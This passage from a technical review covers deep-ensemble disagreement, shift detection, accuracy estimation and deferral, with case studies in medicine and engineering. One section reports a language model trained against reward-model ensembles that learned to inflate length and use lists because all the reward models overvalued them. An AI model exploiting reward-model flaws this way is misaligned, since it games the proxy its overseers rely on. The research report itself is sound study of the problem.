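Detectron's copies start from a trained model and need little further training. With 100 images from CIFAR-10.1, ten training batches were enough to separate shifted from ordinary data almost perfectly. If training goes on too long, the copies eventually learn to disagree on every input, shifted or not. The 100 runs on ordinary data require extra computation, but an engineer can finish them before deployment.

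An alarm means that the hospital's classifier is probably receiving unfamiliar data, but it does not measure how much accuracy the classifier has lost. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a hospital that tested one batch a day would get about 18 false alarms a year. Like any test without labels, Detectron cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, such as a new definition of a disease. Ginsberg and colleagues add that it may miss harmful shifts if the training data do not sufficiently determine a model of the original type. They also warn that an alarm could become an excuse not to serve a population missing from the training data. When they trained a model on light-skinned celebrities, Detectron quickly raised an alarm on pictures of people with darker skin.

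*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) uses Detectron rather than two other shift tests because it needs minimal tuning and performs best with fewer than 100 samples.

### Estimating accuracy from two runs

A hospital would also like to know how many diagnoses are wrong, and disagreement may help estimate this. Two networks that each have an error rate of $\epsilon$ can disagree on a share of inputs between 0 and $2\epsilon$. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found that networks trained on separate datasets disagree on a share close to $\epsilon$. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this also roughly holds for two networks trained on the same data with different seeds.

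They explain the match through calibration. Let $v_k(x)$ be the share of all possible training runs that predict class $k$ for input $x$. Two independent runs give the same answer with probability $\sum_k v_k(x)^2$, and a random run is right with probability $v_y(x)$, where $y$ is the true class. Averaging over the data gives

$$\text{disagreement}=1-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k v_k(x)^2\Big],\qquad \text{error}=1-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k \mathbf 1(y=k)\,v_k(x)\Big].$$

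Suppose the votes are calibrated, so that among inputs where a share $q$ of runs predict class $k$, a share $q$ belong to class $k$. On those inputs, $\mathbf 1(y=k)\,v_k(x)$ averages $q\times q=q^2$, and $v_k(x)^2$ is also $q^2$. The two sums therefore have the same average, so disagreement equals error.

For example, suppose that for each patient in a group, 80% of runs predict "healthy" and the rest predict "sick". Two random runs disagree on a patient with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$. If 80% of these patients are healthy, a random run is wrong on 20% of the healthy patients and 80% of the sick ones, so its error rate is also $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32$.

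The equality gives the error of a single network, so an ensemble of such networks will usually have a lower error than the estimate. The equality requires the votes to be calibrated only on average over the classes, but this condition differs from a low ECE, which concerns only the top class.

Jiang and colleagues tested the theorem with 18-layer networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the networks differed only in their starting weights, the average error was 33.7% and the disagreement 30.7%, so disagreement slightly underestimated the error. When they had separate training data, the figures were 34.1% and 35.4%. The theorem concerns averages over many runs, but a single pair of networks was usually enough for a good estimate.

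They also tested shifted data, using photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet approximately satisfied the equality for most changes of style. The equality failed when networks trained on photographs classified cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches classified photographs.

### Why the condition tends to fail under shift

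Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the votes become less calibrated as disagreement increases, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found this pattern on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 test images. Calibration was markedly worse overall on the shifted CINIC-10 images.

In the example above, suppose 80% of runs still predict "healthy" after a shift, but only 60% of the patients are healthy. The disagreement is still 0.32, but the error rate is now $0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.8=0.44$. Disagreement underestimates the error when the votes are overconfident, and networks tend to become overconfident under shift.

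Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and error cannot exceed a measure of the votes' calibration error. They acknowledge that calculating this measure requires labels, which defeats the purpose, and Kirsch and Gal note that the labels could instead be used to measure the test error directly. The theorem still explains well why disagreement tracks error on in-distribution data, where the votes are often well calibrated.

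### Agreement on a line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, avoid the need for calibration by looking at many networks at once. When networks' shifted accuracy falls on a line against their in-distribution accuracy, they found that agreement between pairs of networks does so too, and that the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. Agreement here is the share of inputs on which two networks predict the same class. Both lines are straight after applying $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function:

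$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution})+b.$$

An engineer can therefore fit $a$ and $b$ to the agreement of many pairs of networks, using only unlabelled shifted data, and then apply them to a network's known in-distribution accuracy. On the FMoW satellite images, for example, the agreement line has $a=0.954$ and $b=-0.121$. For a network with 60% in-distribution accuracy, it predicts a shifted accuracy of 54.8%, while the accuracy line, which requires labels, predicts 53.1%. A refined version of the method also uses the network's own agreement with each of the others.

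The table shows how well straight lines fit and how far the estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points. "Agreement alone" uses agreement between networks as the estimate of accuracy, an idea that Jiang and colleagues studied. "Confidence threshold" estimates accuracy from the share of inputs with confidence above a level chosen on in-distribution data.

| Shifted data | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement | Error, agreement alone | Error, confidence threshold | Error, line method |
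|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| FMoW | 0.998 | 0.995 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 7.4 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 6.8 | 11.9 | 5.5 |

Agreement alone was several points off on every dataset, which supports Kirsch and Gal's objection. The line method was usually within about two points when the lines fitted well, but the confidence threshold method was about as good.

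The method works poorly on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line closely. Unlike with other estimates, an engineer can see this in advance without labels, by checking whether agreement follows a line. Baek and colleagues say that their method beats the alternatives even when accuracy and agreement don't closely follow a line. On iWildCam, however, averaging a network's confidence was slightly more accurate, with an error of 4.5 points.

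The estimates can also be wrong when both lines fit well. On CIFAR-10.2, another recreation of the CIFAR-10 test set, the fits were almost perfect, but the slopes differed (0.77 for accuracy and 0.84 for agreement) and the estimates were off by 3.9 points. For random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other models that are not neural networks, agreement often follows a different line from accuracy. When Baek and colleagues published, nobody had explained why the lines match for neural networks, so an engineer who uses the method relies on a pattern that has held on past benchmarks.

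A standard five-member ensemble provides only ten pairs of networks, all with similar accuracy, which is little data for fitting a line. Copies of a network saved during a single training run can supply more pairs. They make a poor ensemble, but their accuracy varies enough to estimate the slope. With these copies, the estimates were off by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2.

### Mistakes that members share

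If every member makes the same mistake with the same confidence, both $V$ and $D$ are zero. Suppose all members give the same wrong answer on 15% of inputs, and their disagreement and error rates are both 20% on the rest. The true error rate is $0.15+0.85\times0.20=32\%$, but the members disagree on only 17% of inputs. Adding members trained the same way would not close this 15-point gap.

Shared mistakes can come from the data, as when comment classifiers all learn to treat mentions of a demographic group as a sign of toxicity. They can also arise when all the ensemble members learn nearly the same function.

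Banerjee and colleagues examine this problem in systems that send doubtful predictions to a human expert. Such a system can fail by sending the expert a correct prediction, which they call an audit cost, or by accepting a wrong one, which they call an audit risk. Because models can agree on a wrong prediction, a rule based only on agreement can leave a high audit risk.

Their score therefore combines the ensemble's margin between the classes with how much each member's prediction changes when the input's internal representation is slightly perturbed. A prediction that flips under a small change goes to the expert even if all members agree on it. This can expose fragile agreement, but not a false association that all members have learned firmly. Banerjee and colleagues compare each small ensemble with the average over all equally good models, and they count a mistake as unavoidable if this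 average also makes it and fails to flag it. Adding members therefore brings a small ensemble closer to an average that makes the same mistakes without flagging them.

Detectron can find some mistakes that ensemble members share because it trains its copies to give alternative answers that the training data permit. The Camelyon17 results suggest that this can matter a lot, since disagreement between ordinary members gave almost no warning there. But if the training data consistently support a false association, a copy would have to get training examples wrong to reject it, and Detectron does not train copies to do that.

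Labelling a sample of the new data is the most direct protection. If a hospital had radiologists check 200 randomly chosen scans after replacing its scanner, and the software's true error rate were 30%, the standard error of the estimate would be $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/200}\approx3.2$ percentage points. This estimate is less precise than the line method at its best, but it includes the mistakes on which every member agrees.

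## Studies in which independently trained members barely disagree

In some settings the members of an ensemble give nearly the same answer to every input, shifted or not. Averaging them then gives roughly the same answer as a single network but takes several times the compute. Researchers have reported this for graph neural networks, very wide networks, and members that start from the same pretrained weights. Pretraining each member separately can help if the members agree because they share a starting point, but not if the architecture leads them all to learn the same function.

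### Graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as a road network. A graph neural network predicts something about a node by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours, a step called message passing. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested the common assumption that ensembles work as well on graphs as on images. They trained seed ensembles of five networks from scratch on eight datasets and compared each with a single network and with a constant baseline, which makes the same prediction for every test case.

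| Dataset | Task | NLL, constant | NLL, single | NLL, ensemble | Calibration error, single | Calibration error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Classify nodes | 1.946 | 0.612 | 0.600 | 0.123 | 0.122 |
| CiteSeer | Classify nodes | 1.792 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| Tolokers2 | Classify nodes | 0.525 | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| MolHIV | Classify molecules | 0.141 | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.057 | 0.054 |
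| PEMS | Predict traffic speeds | 1.37 | 2.51 | 2.39 | – | – |
| Artnetviews | Predict a number per node | 1.425 | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Chameleon | Predict a number per node | 1.415 | 0.868 | 0.749 | 0.137 | 0.266 |
| QM9 (5% sample) | Predict a molecular property | 1.404 | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.568 | 0.595 |

The worst case was PEMS, where the ensemble predicted traffic speeds more accurately than the constant baseline but had a far worse NLL because it was much too confident. A Gaussian process designed for graphs reached an NLL of 0.98 on the same data. A Bayesian version of the graph network reached 1.32, which was better than the constant baseline by less than the margin of error.

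On the other datasets, the ensembles beat the baseline but were only slightly better than a single network. Vieira and colleagues express the gain as a likelihood ratio, $\exp(\text{NLL}_{\text{single}}-\text{NLL}_{\text{ensemble}})$, which is the typical factor by which the ensemble raises the probability of the correct answer. In the computer-vision studies they cite, the increase is about 20%. On graphs it was about 1% or less for classification and typically about 5% for regression. Chameleon had the largest gain, roughly 14%, but with a wide confidence interval, and its calibration error nearly doubled. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results.

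To create a covariate shift in Tolokers2 and Artnetviews, the researchers trained on nodes whose neighbours were least densely connected to one another and tested on those whose neighbours were most densely connected. The ensemble explained 60% of the variation in Artnetviews before the shift and 36% after it, but its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3% on Artnetviews and below 1% on Tolokers2. For classification, this gain depends only on how much the members' probabilities for the true class differ, so the members must have been right or wrong together on most shifted nodes, with similar confidence.

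### Different weights, nearly the same function

Vieira and colleagues also measured the disagreement itself. In regression, member $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the ensemble's total variance splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose two members predict speeds of 50 and 54 km/h, each with a standard deviation of 10. The aleatoric part of the variance is 100 and the epistemic part is 4, so averaging the members widens the standard deviation only from 10 to 10.2. In the real ensembles, too, the aleatoric part was larger than the epistemic part on every dataset. For classification, the researchers divided the entropy difference $D(x)$ by $\log K$, the entropy of a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes, and the result rarely exceeded 0.1.

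They then kept the ensemble's averaged prediction but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. On Artnetviews and QM9 this hardly changed the NLL, so the gain came from a slightly more accurate prediction rather than from better uncertainty estimates. The best single networks sometimes came close to the ensemble's NLL, so an engineer might get most of the benefit by training several networks and keeping the one that does best on validation data.

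The members' similar predictions could mean that they had similar weights. Vieira and colleagues tested this by averaging the members' weights into one network, which should work well if all the members lie in the same valley of the loss. The averaged network was generally worse than a single member, and in regression its predictions were about as poor as the constant baseline's. The members therefore had different weights but nearly the same function. The failure of averaging is limited evidence that they found separate solutions, because merely reordering a network's units also ruins a weight average. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Fort and colleagues, networks from different seeds also had very different weights, but their predictions differed too.

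### How message passing can limit disagreement

The networks in this study were not especially large (those for CiteSeer had two layers of 20 units), and they did not share pretrained weights. Vieira and colleagues suggest instead that message passing makes neighbouring nodes' predictions similar, which leaves members little room to differ. They measure roughness by summing the squared differences across all links, $\mathcal E(f)=\sum_{(i,j)}(f_i-f_j)^2$. If every member fits the labelled nodes exactly, the variance between members, summed over all nodes, satisfies

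$$V_{\text{epi}}\le\frac{\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where $\rho$ is a limit on the members' average roughness, $\mathcal E_{\min}$ is the least roughness that fits the labels, and $\lambda$ is small when some nodes connect poorly to labelled ones.

In a chain of three nodes whose ends are labeled 0 and 1, a member that predicts $0.5+e$ for the middle node has a roughness of $0.5+2e^2$. The minimum is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 2, so if the members' average roughness is 0.52, the variance of their predictions for the middle node is at most 0.01. Networks that ignore the links can make much rougher predictions, in which case the bound allows much more disagreement.

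The theory fits one result. Neighbouring nodes in Chameleon tend to have different values, so a good model must be less smooth there, and Chameleon gained the most from ensembling among the regression tasks in the table's lower rows. But the bound covers only node predictions, while members also agreed closely in their predictions for whole molecules. It is also only an upper limit, and it cannot explain why the Bayesian network did better than the ensemble on PEMS.

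### Whether a large network already contains an ensemble

Kirsch (2024) argues in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that a large network may already average many smaller predictors internally, which would be another way that size reduces disagreement between separately trained copies.

Suppose an engineer builds an explicit ensemble by dividing 24 trained networks into groups and treating each group's average as one member. If single networks have variance $\sigma^2$, averages of $M$ networks have variance $\sigma^2/M$. Disagreement, measured as the mean squared deviation from the overall average, is then about 22% as large among six groups of four as among 24 single networks, and about 4% as large among two groups of twelve. Grouping does not change the average over all 24 networks, so accuracy and calibration stay the same while the measured disagreement shrinks.

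Kirsch ran this experiment with 24 WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups of networks grew, the groups disagreed less with each other about photographs of house numbers, a type of image they had not been trained on. Their disagreement also gradually became less useful for distinguishing these photographs from CIFAR-10 images. He hypothesizes that wide layers have the same effect inside a single network because they sum the signals of many units.

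To test this hypothesis, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small fully connected networks on MNIST digits and made their layers up to 128 times as wide. Accuracy stayed about the same while disagreement fell on every dataset, as the hypothesis predicts. Mean disagreement was higher on pictures of clothing than on digits, by 0.188 for the narrowest networks and 0.100 for the widest, but the AUROC for telling the two apart rose from 0.824 to 0.848. Because the scores shrank but ranked the images no worse, a detector with a fixed threshold would fail unless the threshold were reset for each network. However, Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found much worse detection with wide networks of this type trained on CIFAR-10.

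He also tried to recover an ensemble from one wide MNIST network by training ten masks, each keeping a subset of the weights. The ten subnetworks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. But the training rewarded masks for differing, so it may have created the disagreement instead of revealing it. The subnetworks' average was also worse than the original network's entropy at detecting images of clothing.

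A second extraction method needed no training. Image classifiers usually average their features over all positions in the image, but Kirsch treated the predictions from separate regions as ensemble members. On ImageNetV2, rejecting images by the disagreement among a ResNet's regional predictions gave better accuracy and NLL than rejecting them by the network's own entropy, but calibration error was worse throughout. The regions show different parts of the image, so their predictions may disagree because their contents differ rather than because the network lacks knowledge.

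Kirsch presents these results as consistent with his hypothesis but not proof of it, and some other evidence counts against it. Kirsch suggests a link to infinite-width theory, in which he says all starting weights lead to the same function. They do in the analysis by Dern and colleagues, but in the analysis by He and colleagues members disagree even at infinite width. A network that contained an ensemble should also be about as well calibrated as one. In the test by Havasi and colleagues, an ImageNet network of twice the usual width had three times the full ensemble's ECE on corrupted images, though doubling the width may be too small a change to show the effect.

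### Reward models with the same or different pretraining

Members can also agree because they started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people would prefer them. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several responses or to train the language model further. Both uses create a dataset shift, because they favour responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

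The researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights), using a different random seed for each copy. They then fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. On in-distribution data, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points.

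When one reward model chose the best of several responses, models from other pretraining runs scored its choice much lower than models from the same run did. Two models from different runs chose different responses out of 16 more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue, at every model size. The gap between models with shared and separate pretraining remained as the models grew.

On the summarisation task with the largest reward models, ensembles did better than a single model, and did best when their members were pretrained separately. A still larger evaluator preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose, 87.3% when the choice used the average of five fine-tuning seeds, and 90% when it used the average of five pretraining seeds. The evaluator was trained on the same preference data and might share the reward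 models' errors, but a separate language model judge also favoured separate pretraining on summaries. On dialogue, that judge found no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in choosing responses.

Separate pretraining did not remove all the shared errors. After further training against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, the language model wrote about half of its dialogue responses as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Its summaries doubled in length. Every reward model had learned to overvalue lists and length, so averaging their scores did not help. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores to penalise disagreement usually did no better than a plain average. Eisenstein and colleagues combined scores rather than probabilities and did not measure calibration.

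### Several classifiers on one frozen network

Members share even more when they are small classifiers on top of a single frozen network. *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026) tested this design with pretrained networks for satellite imagery. For each frozen network, the researchers trained five linear classifiers from different seeds and averaged them.

At the third of five levels of simulated cloud, the mean accuracy of the 16 networks fell from 84% to 34%. Networks pretrained on satellite images had a mean ECE of 0.40, and ensembling lowered it by about 0.04. Networks pretrained on ordinary photographs had a mean ECE of 0.24, and ensembling lowered it by less than 0.01. Under the heaviest cloud, ensembling raised the ECE of one satellite network, Prithvi, by 0.027.

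Fitting a linear classifier to fixed features is a convex problem. With a penalty on large weights, it has only one best solution, so classifiers trained from different seeds approach the same function as training continues. Even the small gains from ensembling may not come from averaging, because the ensembles and the single classifiers used different optimisers.

The frozen network may also hide the shift from the classifiers. Clouds can make the classifiers disagree only by changing the features they receive, and corruption changed the features of the satellite networks less than those of the others. The satellite networks were also more overconfident as a group, although one of them, Panopticon, had equally stable features and the fewest confident errors. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process lowered confidence with the same frozen features. This roughly halved the ECE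 under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. The study does not show whether fine-tuning the whole network would help.

Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, measured the loss of disagreement on CIFAR-10. When they trained the classifiers to have nearly perpendicular weights, the variance of the members' predictions was only 0.00005, against 0.0221 for separately trained networks. They then gave each member a small extra layer and penalised correlation between the members' signals instead of their weights. The variance rose to 0.0093 and the ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.090, though separately trained networks reached an ECE of 0.035. These figures are for in-distribution images, and the paper's other tests use unknown-class data, so the paper does not show whether the method improves calibration under shift.

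### Separating size from a common start

If higher capacity makes members agree, disagreement should fall as networks grow, even when each member trains from scratch. If a shared starting point makes them agree, disagreement at a fixed size should depend on whether the members share a pretraining run. The two causes could be separated by training networks of several sizes and, at each size, comparing members from one pretraining run with members from separate runs on the same data.

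Eisenstein and colleagues came closest to this design. Their reward models agreed more at every size when they shared a pretraining run, and separately pretrained models still often disagreed at 3 billion weights, so capacity cannot be the whole explanation in that range. But each pretraining seed also changed the sample of text the model saw, so some of the difference may come from the data. Kirsch's MNIST experiment isolates capacity, since none of its networks were pretrained, and disagreement fell as width increased. Shared pretraining and greater capacity can therefore both increase agreement, but the graph networks agreed closely without a shared start or unusual width.

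Ensemble members that start from the same weights can still disagree. The fine-tuned language models on WILDS barely disagreed, but the image networks, whose members also shared initial weights, did disagree. BatchEnsemble's nearly identical members on images are a different case because they share most of their weights throughout training.

The main contrary evidence comes from Roschewitz and colleagues, who found that ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were the best calibrated in their tests, both in-distribution and under shift. These results are compatible with the low disagreement in the other studies for two reasons. Their ensembles combined different foundation models, so the members did not share a starting point. The fine-tuned networks were also better calibrated individually, and members that are right 70% of the time at 70% confidence don't need to disagree for their average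 to be calibrated. Low disagreement does the most harm when the members are overconfident, as they were on the cloudy satellite images.

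## Case studies in medicine and engineering

Application studies realistically weigh the consequences of each kind of error, and they often let a system pass a doubtful case to a person. But each study covers one task and a few shifts, often with a small test set. The studies below are all retrospective, meaning that researchers ran finished models on recorded data rather than following a system in routine use.

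### When to defer to a person

Suppose a network gives a thyroid nodule a probability $p$ of being malignant. A clinic can dismiss the nodule, take a biopsy or ask a radiologist to look. If a missed cancer costs $C_{\text{miss}}$, an unnecessary biopsy $C_{\text{biopsy}}$ and a review $C_{\text{review}}$, the expected costs of the three options are

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}},\qquad (1-p)\,C_{\text{biopsy}},\qquad C_{\text{review}}.$$

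If a missed cancer has a loss of 50, an unnecessary biopsy 20 and a review 1, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to dismiss nodules with a probability of malignancy below 2%, biopsy those above 95% and refer the rest for review. This policy depends on the probabilities being calibrated. If nodules with a stated probability of 2% turn out to be malignant 10% of the time at a new clinic, the expected loss from each dismissal is 5 instead of 1.

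An ensemble adds a second possible reason to defer, which is disagreement between its members.

### Thyroid ultrasound

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built a policy of this kind on TN5000, a public set of 5,000 ultrasound images, 71% of them malignant. They trained five networks with different seeds, all starting from the same ImageNet weights, and calibrated each one before averaging. In each of five rounds, they tested on 1,000 images and set the thresholds on 400 others:

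1. Refer an image to a radiologist if the disagreement $D(x)$ exceeds a limit that 80% of the 400 images stay below.
2. Among the remaining images with a probability under 50%, find the highest cut-off below which at least 98% are benign. Suggest no biopsy below it.
3. Among those with a probability of 50% or more, find the lowest cut-off above which at least 95% are malignant. Recommend a biopsy above it.
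4. Refer everything between the two cut-offs.

To test dataset shift, they trained a final ensemble on TN5000 and applied it unchanged to 614 images, 38% of them malignant, from another public set, TN3K. They had designated a stricter policy for this test, with the disagreement limit set so that only 50% of the threshold images fell below it. They also ran the 80% policy, which allows a like-for-like comparison.

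| | TN5000, 80% policy | TN3K, 80% policy | TN3K, 50% policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% | 83.7% |
| Biopsy recommended | 60.0% | 36.0% | 15.3% |
| No biopsy suggested | 8.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Benign among biopsy recommendations | 148 of 3,000 | 83 of 221 | 22 of 94 |
| Malignant among "no biopsy" suggestions | 14 of 443 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The members disagreed more on the new images, and only 20.5% of the images stayed below the limit of the 50% policy. The referrals kept many doubtful cases from getting an automatic answer, but the remaining answers were much less reliable. Under the 80% policy, 38% of the biopsy recommendations were for benign nodules, compared with 5% on TN5000. If the policy had treated benign and malignant images exactly as before, the lower share of cancers in TN3K would have raised this figure to about 17%. The rest of the increase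 reflects worse predictions. The ensemble's ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190, even though Sadib and colleagues had calibrated the members before combining them, which worked better under shift than the reverse order in tests by Roschewitz and colleagues.

Getting all six "no biopsy" suggestions right is weak evidence of accuracy, because a system that is right only 61% of the time would do so about once in twenty tries.

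The thresholds were unstable even without a shift. The cut-off for suggesting no biopsy ranged from 1% to 38% across the five rounds, because few of the 400 images had low probabilities. The share of images referred ranged from 23% to 39%. On TN5000 as a whole, 3.2% of the nodules in the "no biopsy" group were malignant, above the rule's 2% limit for the threshold images.

The disagreement limits were also tiny, between 0.007 and 0.011 on a scale that runs to 0.69 for two classes. At an average probability of 50%, a spread of about seven percentage points between members is enough to exceed a limit of 0.01. When most scores fall in such a narrow range, a small change in the limit can move many cases across it. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compares uncertainty-based deferral with models that learn when to defer, and reports that small threshold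 changes sometimes made the uncertainty-based methods defer every case.

The ensemble's plain confidence was a better basis for referral than disagreement. Sadib and colleagues ranked the TN5000 test images by three scores and calculated the error rate among the retained images, averaged over every possible share of images to retain. The average error rate was 4.5% for disagreement $D(x)$, 3.6% for the variance of the members' predictions and 3.1% for confidence. When the policy used confidence instead of disagreement, it referred about as many images (32.3%) and suggested no biopsy for 0.14% of the malignant ones instead of 0.39%. This fits the finding by Abe and colleagues that disagreement adds little to the members' own uncertainty.

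The ensemble added little on TN5000. With confidence as the referral score, it referred 32.3% of images and a typical single member referred 33.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Sadib and colleagues did not run the single members on TN3K, so the study does not show whether averaging helped under the shift. The drop in scores on TN3K may also overstate the effect of the new source. TN5000 has no patient identifiers, so images of one patient may appear in both training and test data and inflate the original scores. The researchers also cropped the nodules differently in the two datasets, which may account for some of the drop.

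### Sleep scoring

In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) provide the comparison of methods that the thyroid study lacks. The task is to label each four-second segment of a rodent's brain and muscle recordings as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice and tested on 36 more from the same source. The five shifted groups were a set of 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy and four sets from outside laboratories, with four to eight recordings each. One of the outside sets contained mutant mice and another contained rats.

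The researchers trained 20 networks for each of two architectures, U-Sleep (purely convolutional) and CNN-GRU (convolutional and recurrent), and drew 100 ensembles of ten from each pool. They drew with replacement, so a typical ensemble contained about eight different networks. Their comparison includes SWAG and a simpler relative, SWA, which averages the weights from the last phase of one training run into a single network. The table gives NLL, with the shifted figures averaged over the five groups. The last two columns give each system's average rank, based on ranking all 24 systems by NLL within each group, where 1 is best.

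| Method | U-Sleep, in-distribution | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, in-distribution | CNN-GRU, shifted | Rank, in-distribution | Rank, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.161 | 0.423 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.185 | 0.460 | 0.157 | 0.396 | 16.5 | 16.0 |
| SWA | 0.141 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.396 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| SWAG | 0.138 | 0.376 | 0.137 | 0.361 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
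| Plain ensemble | 0.142 | 0.299 | 0.141 | 0.347 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Ensemble of SWA networks | 0.133 | 0.315 | 0.133 | 0.382 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 0.133 | 0.311 | 0.136 | 0.352 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The in-distribution ranking held only partly under shift. Single networks and temperature scaling stayed near the bottom and ensembles of SWAG models stayed near the top, but the order in between changed. SWA, which needs only one network at prediction time, had looked better than a plain ensemble on ordinary mice but fell well behind it under shift. The plain ensemble had the best average NLL on the shifted groups for both architectures.

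Ensembling also improved accuracy under shift. For U-Sleep, macro F1 rose from 76.0 to 82.1 on the shifted groups and from 89.7 to 91.7 in-distribution. For CNN-GRU, the gain on the shifted groups was smaller, from 77.1 to 79.7.

SWAG is a serious alternative to the plain ensemble because it needs only one training run. It achieved 58% of the ensemble's improvement in NLL under shift for U-Sleep and 82% for CNN-GRU. But it used 30 sampled networks for each prediction, so it needed three times as much prediction compute as the ensemble of ten. The study did not compare the ensemble with a larger single network given the same training budget.

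The ensemble's probabilities were also better for deciding which windows to defer. Sørensen and colleagues removed the most uncertain windows from the shifted recordings and averaged the error on the remaining windows over every possible share kept. This average fell from 5.4% for a single U-Sleep network to 2.7% for the ensemble, and from 5.5% to 3.6% for CNN-GRU. Part of this gain comes from the ensemble's higher accuracy.

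Other uses of the same uncertainty score gained less. The AUROC for predicting which windows two human scorers would label differently was about 0.76 with or without an ensemble. Splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts brought no consistent improvement. The ensemble raised U-Sleep's AUROC for detecting shifted recordings from 0.72 to 0.81, but SPINDLE, an older sleep-scoring program with much worse NLL, reached 0.88.

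Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, had earlier found that the ranking of methods changed across datasets. Their networks predict from dashboard video whether a pedestrian will cross the road. Temperature scaling had the best average ECE of six methods in ordinary tests, at 0.042, but the second worst in their test of shift, at 0.085. The shift test averaged three networks, each trained on a different dataset, and one was always trained on the dataset that the test images came from. The test is therefore weak evidence about seed ensembles, and it mixes the effect of averaging with the effect of shift.

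### Simulated car aerodynamics

Engineers use simulators to calculate how air flows around a new car. A neural surrogate is a network that imitates the simulator in a fraction of the time, and the engineer must decide which designs still need a full simulation. In the NVIDIA study *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates to predict the pressure and friction at each point on a car's surface. They trained on 3,252 fastbacks (cars with a sloping rear) and tested on 100 unseen fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (with a separate boot) and 100 estate cars. They compared an ensemble of five networks with a single network, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes, and a Gaussian process on top of a neural network.

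Disagreement separated estate cars from fastbacks well, with an AUROC of 0.883, the best of the methods. For notchbacks the AUROC was 0.562, close to guessing. Failing to detect notchbacks was fairly harmless, because the ensemble's pressure error rose by only 4% on them. On estate cars the error rose by 35% and disagreement by only 11%. An engineer who used disagreement to estimate the error would notice that the estate cars were unfamiliar but badly underestimate how much worse the predictions were.

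Within a single car, disagreement between ensemble members was moderately good at showing where the errors were. Its rank correlation with error across points was about 0.55 for every body style, compared with about 0.71 for the Gaussian process's total uncertainty. With five members, the estimate of spread at each point also has a standard error of roughly 35%, even under ideal conditions.

Ranges based on disagreement alone were much too narrow. On fastbacks, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it 68% of the time. Tangsali and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the spread by constants between 2.6 and 3.4, fitted on 100 other fastbacks. Coverage rose to 95.4% on fastbacks and was still 94.7% on estate cars, against 92.9% for dropout and 91.1% for the Gaussian process. The correction fitted on familiar designs transferred well to estate cars, unlike temperature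 scaling on heavily corrupted images. The coverage figures average over pressure and friction, so they can look good even though the pressure errors grew more than the disagreement did.

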